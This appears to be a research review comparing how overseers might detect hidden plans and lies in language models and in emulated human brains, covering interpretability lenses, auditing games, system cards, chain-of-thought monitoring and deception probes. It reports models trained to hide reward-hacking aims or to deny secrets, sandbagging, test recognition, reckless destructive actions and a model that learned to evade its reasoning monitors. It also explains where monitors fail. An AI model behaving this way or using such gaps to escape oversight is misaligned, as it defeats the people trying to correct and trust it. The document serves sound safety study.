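Gurnee's group put activations into words with a method that needs less compute. A language model's last step multiplies its final activations by a fixed table W, which gives a score for every token it could produce. An older method, the logit lens, applies W to activations from earlier layers as if they were the final ones. This works poorly in the early layers because they represent things differently from the last layer.

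The group's Jacobian lens corrects for the difference. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations would alter the final activations, both for the current token and for later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand texts to get a table J, and the scores for the activations h are then

W · norm(Jh)

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. The average matters because it picks out what the activations would generally dispose the model to say, whether or not it is about to say it. The output is a ranked list of words. When the group told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" came top in several layers although the model wrote only about the painting. When told to ignore a topic, models represented it less often than when told to think about it, but more often than when nobody mentioned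 it.

Only a few of these word directions are strongly active at once, and together they account for at most 10 percent of the variation in the activations. The group calls this part of the activity the J-space. To test how much it matters, they split a concept's representation into parts inside and outside the J-space, then swapped each part separately.

| Swap | The model names the new item (among its top five words) | The model reasons from the new item (top answer) |
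|---|---|---|
| Word directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Part of the concept outside it | 5% | 28% |

The part inside the J-space carried only about 6 to 15 percent of the concept's variation but had most of the effect on reasoning. When the researchers stopped the outside part from influencing the J-space, that part's success rate in the reasoning test fell from 28 to 6 percent. The share of activity that a method explains can therefore be a poor guide to its value, since a small part may hold most of what an overseer wants to know.

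Some behaviour bypasses the J-space. While a model was reading a Spanish passage, the group swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. The model then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. According to Anthropic, a model that could not use its J-space still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities. A harmful habit that training had made automatic might therefore not show up in the lens, and Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the lens would reveal every sophisticated plan.

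The lens also works poorly for concepts that have no single-token name, and it doesn't show how the words it lists are related. If the list contained "copy", "key" and "supervisor", an overseer could not tell whether the model planned to copy the key without its supervisor's knowledge or to report a supervisor for copying it.

The researchers compare the J-space to the global workspace proposed in a theory of how human brains make information available for speech and reasoning. According to the theory, many specialised processes run separately and unconsciously, and a thought becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Stanislas Dehaene, one of the theory's main developers, discussed the findings with the group before publication. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the group revised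 its report partly in response to their questions.

If human brains have such a workspace, an emulation's overseers would have a promising place to look for deliberate plans. To build a lens for it, they would need a substitute for the table W, because people act by moving muscles. They could use the patterns in the engineer's speech areas that go with each word. Instead of computing gradients, they could change a pattern slightly in many copies of the emulation and record which words became more likely over the next few seconds. This would be far slower than building a lens for a language model, and the result would depend on how long they waited.

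A lens that reads out only words would also miss part of what the engineer was thinking. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that language models favour words because words are their only output, and they expect human workspaces to include images and intended movements as well. The engineer could also think privately about a plan for an hour without writing anything. A language model that needs more steps of reasoning than its layers allow has to write something down and read it back, and its overseers can read it too.

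## Auditing trained networks for hidden aims

An attribution graph can explain why a model answered "Austin", but identifying the model's intentions requires considering every answer it might give. A model with a hidden aim may behave normally in almost every case. To test whether people can detect such an aim, researchers plant one in a language model and ask others to find it without telling them what it is.

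### A planted aim and the people who looked for it

The best-known of these auditing games comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues (2025). They trained a model to engage in reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in whatever grades its answers instead of answering well, and to keep this aim secret. One symptom was that the model recommended bottled water too often. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the aim. In another game, auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify the ones that were underperforming on purpose.

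Four teams are too few to show which methods work best, and no team can repeat the same game because it would already know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. Their investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools. In one run, the agent examined the model's internals, suspected the fondness for bottled water, and then confirmed it by asking the model questions.

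A single run found the hidden aim 13 percent of the time. Runs often failed because the agent fixed on an early idea and stopped looking for others. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. The interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to success, so reading the internals added something to reading outputs. However, the researchers developed and tested the agents on the same game, which may have made the agents look better than they are.

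The emulated engineer's overseers could not repeat the training data search on her, because her equivalent of training data is her childhood, schooling and working life, and nobody has a searchable record of those.

### Fifty-six models with secrets

A tool that works on one planted aim might fail on the next, so Sheshadri's group built a larger test. They gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some copies on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. They then used either a milder or a stronger form of training to teach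 each model not to confess, producing 56 models in all.

The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied openings, written by a second AI model, for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
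| Many varied prompts that made the target write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked without access to the models' internal activations. Tools that read or changed activations raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average, but only on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools. Steering models towards honesty hurt its performance because their outputs often included false confessions, which the agent wasted time investigating.

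The internal tools did have some successes. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when someone mentioned specific legislation. In one of the models, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs by chatting alone. It succeeded in eight when it also had a sparse autoencoder, whose features for regulation and criticism of government suggested what to ask about. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, but in 15 with each of two outside tools.

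The agent sometimes had relevant evidence and did not use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code designed only to pass the tests. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is closely related to the hidden behavior, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is hard to think of the right hypothesis but easy to check it. An overseer searching an emulated engineer's activity for signs of a hidden plan would have the same problem with far more data. A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5, which was far from the strongest model available by late 2026, might do better.

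### How much a clean audit should reassure

Suppose that an overseer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that an audit then finds nothing. If the audit detects a real aim with probability s and never reports one that is absent, the chance that the model has one falls to

0.1(1 − s) / [0.1(1 − s) + 0.9]

| Audit | s | Remaining chance of a hidden aim |
|---|---|---|
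| Average over all tools, on the hardest of the 56 models | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| Pooled agents, on the reward-hacking model | 42% | 6.1% |
| Best tool, on models trained on documents, with milder training against confession | 86.6% | 1.5% |

The first two audits barely change the overseer's opinion. The third changes it a great deal, partly because of how the researchers planted the behaviour. The models had learned it from documents, and the tool had them continue plain text, so they tended to produce more of what they had read. The assumption about false reports is also generous, because an agent that makes ten guesses about one hidden behaviour will usually get at least nine wrong.

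### Planted aims and aims that nobody planned

The main objection to these games is that real hidden aims may be harder to find. Training a finished model to do one extra thing changes a small, recognisable part of its internals. Minder's group, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, compared models' activations before and after such training. An AI agent that could see the comparison inferred the subject of the training much better than agents that could only ask questions. An aim that developed gradually throughout training might be spread through the network, and auditors would have no earlier version without that aim to compare.

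The same distinction would apply to the engineer. If she became disloyal after her employer started running her, the operators could compare her with the copy they saved on her first day, but they would have no loyal copy to compare her with if she was already disloyal at the time of the scan.

Defenders of planting aims reply that it is the only way to measure what an audit misses. When auditors find nothing in an ordinary model, nobody knows whether they failed or there was nothing to find. Sheshadri's group also tried to avoid easy targets by varying how they planted the behaviours and training the models not to confess. That training might make a planted aim harder to find than a natural one, since a model that picked up an odd aim by accident may never have learned to hide it.

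Auditors have also found behaviours that nobody planted. Tools developed by Bricken's group helped to uncover some in Claude Opus 4, including a "spiritual bliss" state that its conversations tended to drift into. Researchers also used descriptions of activations to trace Claude's unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data. These cases show that auditing is useful outside auditing games, although neither involved an aim that the model was trying to conceal.

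The conversations in an automated audit are artificial, and a model may detect this. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an auditing agent real instructions, tools and code for building its scenarios. The average realism score, which measures how hard the resulting conversations are to distinguish from real use, rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. The models' rate of cheating did not change significantly in the more realistic versions.

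### Internal readings in release decisions

Developers usually publish a system card with each model they release, a long report on how the model performed in tests and what risks it might pose. By 2026, Anthropic's cards routinely included analyses of the model's internals. The cards give some idea of what the company looked for and how much the findings mattered.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) covers large-scale monitoring of activations, experiments that suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, and a search for thoughts about graders that the model did not write down. The company reported preliminary evidence of such thoughts and judged that they had only modest effects on behaviour, but called the trend worth watching. An interest in what the grader wants is a weak form of the aim that Marks's group planted, and here it seems to have arisen unintentionally.

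The finding that comes closest to reading a model's intentions concerns Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware, while it acted, that the actions were transgressive. This matters to an overseer because it distinguishes a knowing breach from a mistake. But the testers had already seen the reckless actions, so the internal evidence helped them interpret known behaviour rather than discover a hidden aim.

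None of these readings seems to have stopped a release. Suppressing Claude Opus 4.7's internal signs of test recognition made the model more deceptive, by a larger margin than in earlier models. According to allthings.how, Anthropic said that this needed further work and had not fully resolved it before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts the analysis of internals under the heading "Reliability of this assessment", beside a check for deliberate underperformance. The company therefore seems to use this analysis mainly to test whether it can trust the behavioural results.

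Events outside the laboratory's planned tests of character had a clearer effect on its risk estimates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic misalignment harm from "very low" to "low" because of uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

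Both cards refer to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) for the full argument. In it, the company claims that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". It gives four supporting claims. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial and a review of the training the models actually received each make it only "somewhat unlikely". Internal readings contribute to one part of this argument. Among the argument's limitations, the company lists that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

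That part became weaker in November 2026 with the release of Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model suspected it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic said makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi adds that Anthropic accepted that the model's greater abilities weakened the claim based on the alignment assessment, but thought the other evidence was more than sufficient. thezvi tentatively agreed with the "low" rating. The worry was that if a company updates its argument a little with each release, it could keep relying on the argument after it has stopped being credible, since no single change looks decisive.

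### Reasoning that a model writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, which gives auditors a source of evidence that a brain does not provide. An overseer can read the chain of thought without a decoder, and it may contain a plan in plain words before the model acts.

A model's written reasoning can be informative because the model has to write down any reasoning that is too long for its layers, whereas the emulated engineer can plan silently. But a decision that takes only a few steps may not appear in the text. Training can also shape the text like any other output, so a model might learn to write reasons that look good. Anthropic judged Opus 4.8's written reasoning to be a good reflection of what the model went on to do. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that monitoring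 the text misses whatever the model doesn't write down. It adds that the evaluators were mostly models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The unwritten thoughts about graders illustrate the first problem and show how internal readings can help with it.

In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* recalled a year later. By then, this way of monitoring had become less reliable for OpenAI's flagship model. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, that the model had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to Forkast, a score measuring this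 control rose from 16.1 to 60.9 percent. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded.

OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had asked for evasion. It found no evidence that the model hid reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flags depended partly on the model's written reasoning, however, some of the drop could come from Astra writing less that would incriminate it rather than from better behaviour. The company concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

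Part of the concern is the model's design. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. This lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. A model that looped for long enough could work out an entire plan in its activations, as the engineer can in her head. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping written reasoning readable.

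## Detecting lies in people and in language models

An overseer who searches for a hidden plan and fails to find it could ask about it and check whether the answer is a lie. People detect lies poorly without help. According to *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector*, they correctly tell a stranger's lies from truths about 54 percent of the time, and police officers and psychiatrists do no better. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of lying in the brain, and more recently in the activations of language models. Few other tasks allow such a direct comparison between reading a brain and reading a network.

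### Brain activity during a lie

One way to look for lies is to compare a person's brain activity when she lies with when she tells the truth. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* explains that this method assumes the truth comes to mind first, so a liar has to suppress it, and a brain scanner should pick up the conflict. In group averages, most studies find more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex during deception. But *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* notes that even studies with similar procedures have not fully replicated one another's findings.

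A court needs to know whether a particular person is lying, so group averages are not enough. *Functional MRI Lie Detection* reports that two research groups claimed about 90 percent accuracy for individuals, and that two companies, No Lie MRI and Cephos, launched in 2006 to sell the method. *Integrating Brain Science and Law* points out that such figures come from controlled conditions with willing, fairly relaxed volunteers. *fMRI and Lie Detection*, a briefing on neuroscience and law, reports that in August 2012 a Maryland judge refused to admit a scan that might have helped the defendant in a murder trial, because scientists did not generally accept the method. A month later, a federal appeals court upheld a decision to exclude similar evidence from a fraud case.

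Lies are hard to detect in brain recordings partly because the recordings are noisy. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* cites an average reliability of 0.397 for fMRI tasks, where 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same relative scores when scanned again. EEG has a similar problem. In *Deception Detection from Five-Channel Wearable EEG on LieWaves*, a 2026 study of 27 people, a model correctly classified 66.7 percent of sessions from people it had not trained on, with an AUC of 0.58. A second model correctly classified 99.94 percent of short stretches of recording from people it had trained on. The researchers call that figure an optimistic upper bound, partly because the stretches overlapped heavily.

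A decoder may also detect something that merely accompanies lying. Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, scanned people playing games in which they had a motive to mislead another player. A decoder trained on these deceptions also predicted people's behaviour in a control task that involved no deception, so much of its apparent success came from other mental processes. The group then retrained it to predict deception while performing no better than chance on the control task. This made it a more valid measure of deception, although a control task can only remove the confounds it contains.

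Some deception involves no false statement. In *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, players chose whether to lie, and the researchers also counted a true message as deceptive if the sender expected the other player to disregard it. Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Neural mechanisms of deception in a social context* (2020). Players who intended to deceive, with either a true or a false message, had more activity in several brain regions than players who were being honest. One of these regions, where the right temporal and parietal lobes meet, helps people work out what others are thinking, so an honest engineer explaining a fault to a confused colleague would presumably use it too.

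### Recognition of a concealed fact

Another method tests whether someone recognises a fact that she claims not to know, rather than whether she is lying. Suppose a burglar stole a watch. The examiner shows the suspect a watch, a ring, a camera, a coin and a phone, and measures her response to each. If she doesn't know what the burglar took, she has a one in five chance of responding most strongly to the watch. With six such questions about different details, she has only a 1.7 percent chance of responding most strongly to the right item at least four times. The examiner therefore knows the false-alarm rate without having recorded any lies, as long as the items are equally striking to an innocent person.

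Many examiners measure sweating, breathing and heart rate. Others use EEG electrodes to detect the P300, a peak in voltage about 300 milliseconds after a person sees something rare and meaningful (*Item Roles Explored in a Modified P300-Based CTP Concealed Information Test*).

Tests for concealed knowledge give better results than tests for lies. *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test* cites a meta-analysis in which recognition tests caught 83 percent of people with the hidden knowledge and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the others. *Effects of Mood on Psychophysiological Detection of Concealed Information* reports that the skin responses of people with and without the knowledge differed by 1.55 standard deviations. If both groups' responses follow bell curves with the same spread, that gives an AUC of 0.86. Studies of brain signals are often small.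 *Neurophysiological Approaches to Lie Detection* describes one that used the P300 to tell whether ten people recognised faces, with a median accuracy of 81.9 percent.

The strongest claims come from Lawrence Farwell, who calls his version brain fingerprinting. *Brain fingerprinting field studies comparing P300-MERMER and P300 brainwave responses* (Farwell, Richardson and Richardson, 2012) reports no errors in 76 tests, some of which offered $100,000 to anyone who could beat them. Even taken at face value, that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4 percent. *A comment on Farwell (2012)* (Meijer, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues, 2012) had already objected that a review in which Farwell claimed perfect accuracy misrepresented the technique's scientific status.

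A recognition test shows what someone knows, but not how they learned it. A suspect who had read about the stolen watch in a newspaper would fail even if innocent. The examiner must also know the fact already, so the test is of little use for discovering a plan that nobody else has heard of.

### Training a deception probe

Much of the recent work on detecting lies in language models starts from a probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's group published in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train such a probe. Researchers instruct the model to pretend to be an honest person in some examples and a deceptive person in others. They write the model's reply themselves, using the same true or false statement after both instructions. They leave out the statement's last five tokens, so a reply might stop at "The blue whale is the", before it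 is clear whether the statement is true. They then train the probe to predict from one layer's activations which instruction the model received.

To score a new reply with T tokens, the researchers average the probe's output over the tokens:

s = (1/T) Σₜ (w·hₜ + b)

where hₜ is the list of activations at token t. They flag the reply if s is above a threshold τ, which they set so that only 1 percent of replies to ordinary requests exceed it.

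Goldowsky-Dill's group reported AUCs above 0.96 on tests that included a simulated trading bot lying to its boss about insider trading, and a detection rate of at least 96 percent for deceptive replies at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that detection rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the detection threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole replies. When they corrected it, the detection rate on a set of role-played lies fell from 96 to 73.2 percent. At the corrected rate, if one reply in 1,000 were a lie, false alarms would outnumber detected lies by about 14 to 1.

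### Lies that the probe was not trained on

Natarajan's group tried the same method on Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model from Google, using ten sets of deceptive and honest replies. The average AUC was 0.689. On questions that pressed the model to contradict facts it had learned, it was 0.374, which is worse than guessing. But when the group trained a probe on examples from the same set it was tested on, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate lies from honest replies, but the standard probe had learned the wrong difference. The group also trained probes with many other pairs of instructions. Choosing the best probe for each set after seeing the results raised the average to only 0.797.

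*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models. In its hardest part, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although it has answered it correctly elsewhere. Honest replies often use exactly the same words, because sometimes the model really doesn't know. The benchmark's own probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUC of 0.12 on these denials.

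Al Zami and colleagues tried a method that resembles the recognition test. They wrote "I do not know the answer" as the model's reply to questions it could answer and to questions nobody could answer, such as those about unrecorded details of real places. They used the difference between the average activations in the two cases as a direction for concealed knowledge. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two of the four models, and narrowly in a third. Across the whole benchmark, none of the six detectors they compared caught even half the lies in any model with false alarms allowed on 1 percent of each set's honest answers.

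von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the reason such probes fail. They had models answer factual questions as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Goldowsky-Dill's probe did well, with an AUC of 0.86, when the false answers followed an instruction to play the character and the true ones did not. When both followed the same instruction, it fell to 0.44. In another test, the model had to put the answer to a sum in square brackets, and the researchers supplied either a wrong answer in square brackets or the right answer in round ones. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, between 0.03 and 0.39. They had apparently learned to detect disobedience, which usually goes with dishonesty in models that have been trained to be honest.

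Von Klinski and colleagues used a remedy similar to Lee's. They added training examples in which the model was told to answer wrongly, and labelled each answer by whether it was true. The new probe had an AUC of 0.98 on the characters even when both answers followed the same instruction. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, likewise found that training on varied writing styles raised the AUC on unfamiliar styles to about 0.98. Both results suggest that better training data can fix a known weakness, although von Klinski's group expects others to remain.

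### The two kinds of detector compared

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | Usually tens of volunteers, often lying on instruction | Tens of thousands of replies, often lies that researchers prompted or trained |
| Signal quality | Indirect and noisy, with an average reliability of 0.397 for fMRI tasks | Exact values for every activation |
| Generalisation | AUC of 0.58 on new people in the 2026 EEG study | Average AUC of 0.69 on new kinds of lie, as Natarajan and colleagues found |
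| False alarms | About 4 percent in recognition tests, but poorly known for lie tests outside the laboratory | Researchers can set the rate at 1 percent, but may then miss most lies |
| Performance without cooperation | Largely unknown, because most volunteers were willing | Largely unknown, because Cooney and colleagues and most others did not test models trained to evade detection |

Researchers get far better data and signals from language models than from people, but lie detectors for models still do poorly on unfamiliar lies. The AUCs in the table are not strictly comparable, since the EEG study tested new people and Natarajan's group tested new situations on the same model.

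### Lies on instruction and lies with a purpose

A volunteer who lies because a researcher told her to is hardly deceiving anyone, since the researcher already knows the truth. She also has little to gain from lying and little to lose if caught. The emulated engineer would lie about a hidden plan because she wanted it to succeed, and nobody knows how similar the two kinds of lie are inside a brain.

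Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, make the same complaint about language models. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning an attempt to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. In one test, the model plays a secret agent, and the president asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro said everything was secure but added stage directions about its ramrod posture, so it probably took the exchange for fiction. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may do so by reflex, without trying to influence what Alice believes.

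It can also be unclear what a model believes. When Smith's group told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They suspect that the instruction had changed its belief about itself, in which case the claim to be Qwen was not a lie. Von Klinski's group avoids the question by counting as a lie any statement that contradicts what the model says in its normal role. This definition makes sense for protecting users from false information, but an overseer looking for bad intentions would not want an alarm every time a model role-played as a flat-earther.

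Cooney and colleagues tried to establish beliefs before testing for lies. They trained 13 models to keep secrets and to reason about them in writing, but to deny them when asked. One model believed its user was a woman. It said it didn't know the user's gender, but used feminine forms when it translated the user's sentences into French. The better pair of models with secrets about the user's gender acted on the belief 78 percent of the time in tasks unlike those in their training, which is reasonable evidence that they held it.

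The detectors did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly identified. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Told to lie | Trained to keep a secret |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
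| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another AI model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the secret, which made them easier to detect. Cooney's group acknowledges that the problem is partly circular. To label a statement as a lie, someone must already have a way to find out what the model believes, so any test will leave out the lies that nobody can detect.

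Researchers can establish what a volunteer believes more easily than why she lies, because they can show her a card and ask about it a moment later. In *Neural Representation in mPFC Reveals Hidden Selfish Motivation in White Lies*, Kim and Kim (2021) compared brain activity during lies that benefited both the liar and someone else with activity during purely selfish and purely altruistic lies. They took a resemblance to the selfish lies as a sign of a selfish motive. People whose brain activity showed a stronger resemblance told the mutually beneficial lies faster, which fits this interpretation, but the researchers had no independent record of anyone's motive to check it against.

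### What full read access to a brain would add

An emulation's operators would not have to rely on a noisy signal. For a measure with a reliability of 0.397, perfect recording could make the correlation with lying up to about 60 percent stronger. The operators could also train a detector on the engineer's own brain, which would avoid the loss of accuracy that occurs when a detector is used on new people.

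Researchers who train probes on language models already have full read access, so their results suggest how far the same access would help overseers detect lies in an emulated brain. Natarajan's probes read the same model throughout, and they were nearly perfect on the kinds of lie they had trained on but often poor on others. I expect a detector for an emulated brain to have the same weakness. It would reliably catch the kinds of lie the overseers had examples of, but it could miss the emulated person lying about a plan to betray them, because they would have no examples of that.

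Recognition tests might gain more from read access, because they don't need examples of lies. Suppose the overseers find an unexplained account on one of the grid's servers and the engineer denies knowing about it. They could show her the account's name among four similar ones and read her response to each from millions of neurons. They could also restart her from the same saved state before each name, so that no name became familiar during the test. A clear response to the account's name would show that she had seen it before, though she might have come across it innocently.

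Complete records might also help with the shortage of genuine lies. The engineer will presumably tell small ones, as most people do. If she says she read this morning's fault report, but the record of what she saw shows she never opened it, then unless she misremembered, the operators have a recording of a lie she told for her own reasons. Developers can collect similar examples from language models by checking a model's claims about what it did against the logs. Over several years the operators might gather hundreds of these lies, but a detector trained on small lies about paperwork could still miss a lie about an escape.

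## Experiments on copies of an emulated mind

Overseers who have no recording of a lie about an escape could try to get one by tempting a copy of the engineer. They could save her state, start a copy from it, have a stranger offer the copy a way out of the company's computers, and watch what it does. They could then repeat the experiment from the same saved state, which psychologists can't do with a living person because she would remember the first offer.

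### What copies add to recordings

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that tests an emulation called Emma. The company repeatedly tricks her into believing that she has escaped into the real world and can copy herself, change her goals or kill her enemies. Whenever she chooses badly, the company erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. Bradley and Saad wrote the story as a moral warning, but it also illustrates how overseers could repeatedly test and alter an emulation as well as observe it.

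Rewinding would let the overseers change one fact and keep everything else the same. Suppose the stranger makes the offer with the engineer's supervisor logged on in half of the runs and absent in the rest. Every copy starts with the same memories and the same mood. If copies accept more often when the supervisor is away, and the difference is too large to be chance, her absence is the reason. The overseers could also give both copies in a pair the same random numbers. The two brains would then behave identically until one copy noticed that the supervisor was missing, and the first neurons to differ would show where that information arrived. After that, the differences would probably spread through the brain too fast to follow.

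Overseers could alter the brain instead of the situation. Suppose 12 of 100 copies accept the offer, but only 3 of 100 accept after the overseers silence a suspected circuit. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, which is decent evidence about a single circuit. But searching 1,000 circuits at 100 runs each would take 100,000 runs and produce about 30 false leads, so the overseers would have to retest their leads with new runs.

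The runs would also provide labels for training a decoder. If 12 percent accepted, 3,000 runs would give about 360 acceptances and 2,640 refusals, all from the same starting brain. A decoder could learn what precedes an acceptance without relying on anyone's testimony. But a loyal engineer would supply no acceptances, and neither would a disloyal one who suspected a trap.

### How much 3,000 refusals would prove

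Suppose that every copy refuses. If each copy accepts with probability p, the chance that none of n copies accepts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

A clean result would have been unlikely if the true rate were higher than about 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, this limit is 3/n, where n is the number of trials.

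A rate of 1 in 1,000 may not be low enough. If a company employs 1,000 copies of the engineer and each of them gets one real offer, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one accepts. The overseers would need three million runs to bring the limit down to one in a million.

Researchers might not be able to afford that many runs. At djbinder's estimate of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, 3,000 one-hour runs would cost $60 million to $240 million, and three million would cost $60 billion to $240 billion. The cost could fall to as little as a fifth of that if the emulation ran at about five times real time, the highest speed djbinder considers feasible. Shorter runs would also cost less, and five minutes is long enough to hear a stranger's offer. But studying a plan that takes a week to form would require week-long runs, and 3,000 of those would cost $10 billion to $40 billion at normal speed.

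Developers already run experiments like these cheaply on language models. They can repeat a prompt, change one word of it, alter some activations or put the model in a tempting situation, and the model keeps no memory of the experiment unless they allow it. The auditors in Sheshadri's study ran 896 investigations with each set of tools.

The 1-in-1,000 limit also holds only if the runs are independent. If the copies get the same inputs and the same random numbers, 3,000 runs are one run repeated. With new random numbers each time, the formula is valid, but only for this engineer, in this state of mind, hearing this offer. It doesn't cover an offer from her sister, or the same offer a year later.

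To cover more cases, the overseers might stage 30 different situations and run each 100 times. Copies in the same situation will tend to make the same choice, so each extra run adds less information than a new situation would. Statisticians estimate the number of independent runs that such a sample is worth as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where n is the total number of runs, m is the number in each situation and ρ is the correlation between choices in the same situation. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth about 59 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 20. If copies in the same situation always choose alike, the runs are worth only 30.

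Copies also share blind spots and insights. If the stranger's voice sounds slightly artificial and one copy realizes that the offer is a test, most of the others probably will too. If a company wants to know whether emulated people in general are trustworthy, testing 3,000 copies of one engineer gives it a sample of only one person.

Emma's makers also undermine their own statistics by adjusting her until she passes. If 20 adjusted versions of her each have a true betrayal rate of 1 in 1,000 runs, each version has a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 runs without a betrayal, so there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of them does. If the company deploys the first version that passes, it should test that version again in situations that weren't used to choose it.

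### Using emulations before anyone trusts them

The first emulations that can do useful work may not be trustworthy. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (2012), Shulman suggested that they might resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs, gradually altered to improve performance, more than faithful copies of carefully chosen people. A company or state that waited for better emulations could lose an enormous competitive advantage. He asked whether the untrusted emulations could help develop trustworthy ones sooner.

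Humans would have to supervise their work, in case they tried to escape or sabotage the project, and supervision is slow. Shulman's example is an emulation that works a hundred times faster than a person. If human checking takes a fraction f of the time that people would have needed for the whole job, the overall speed-up is

1 / (f + 1/100)

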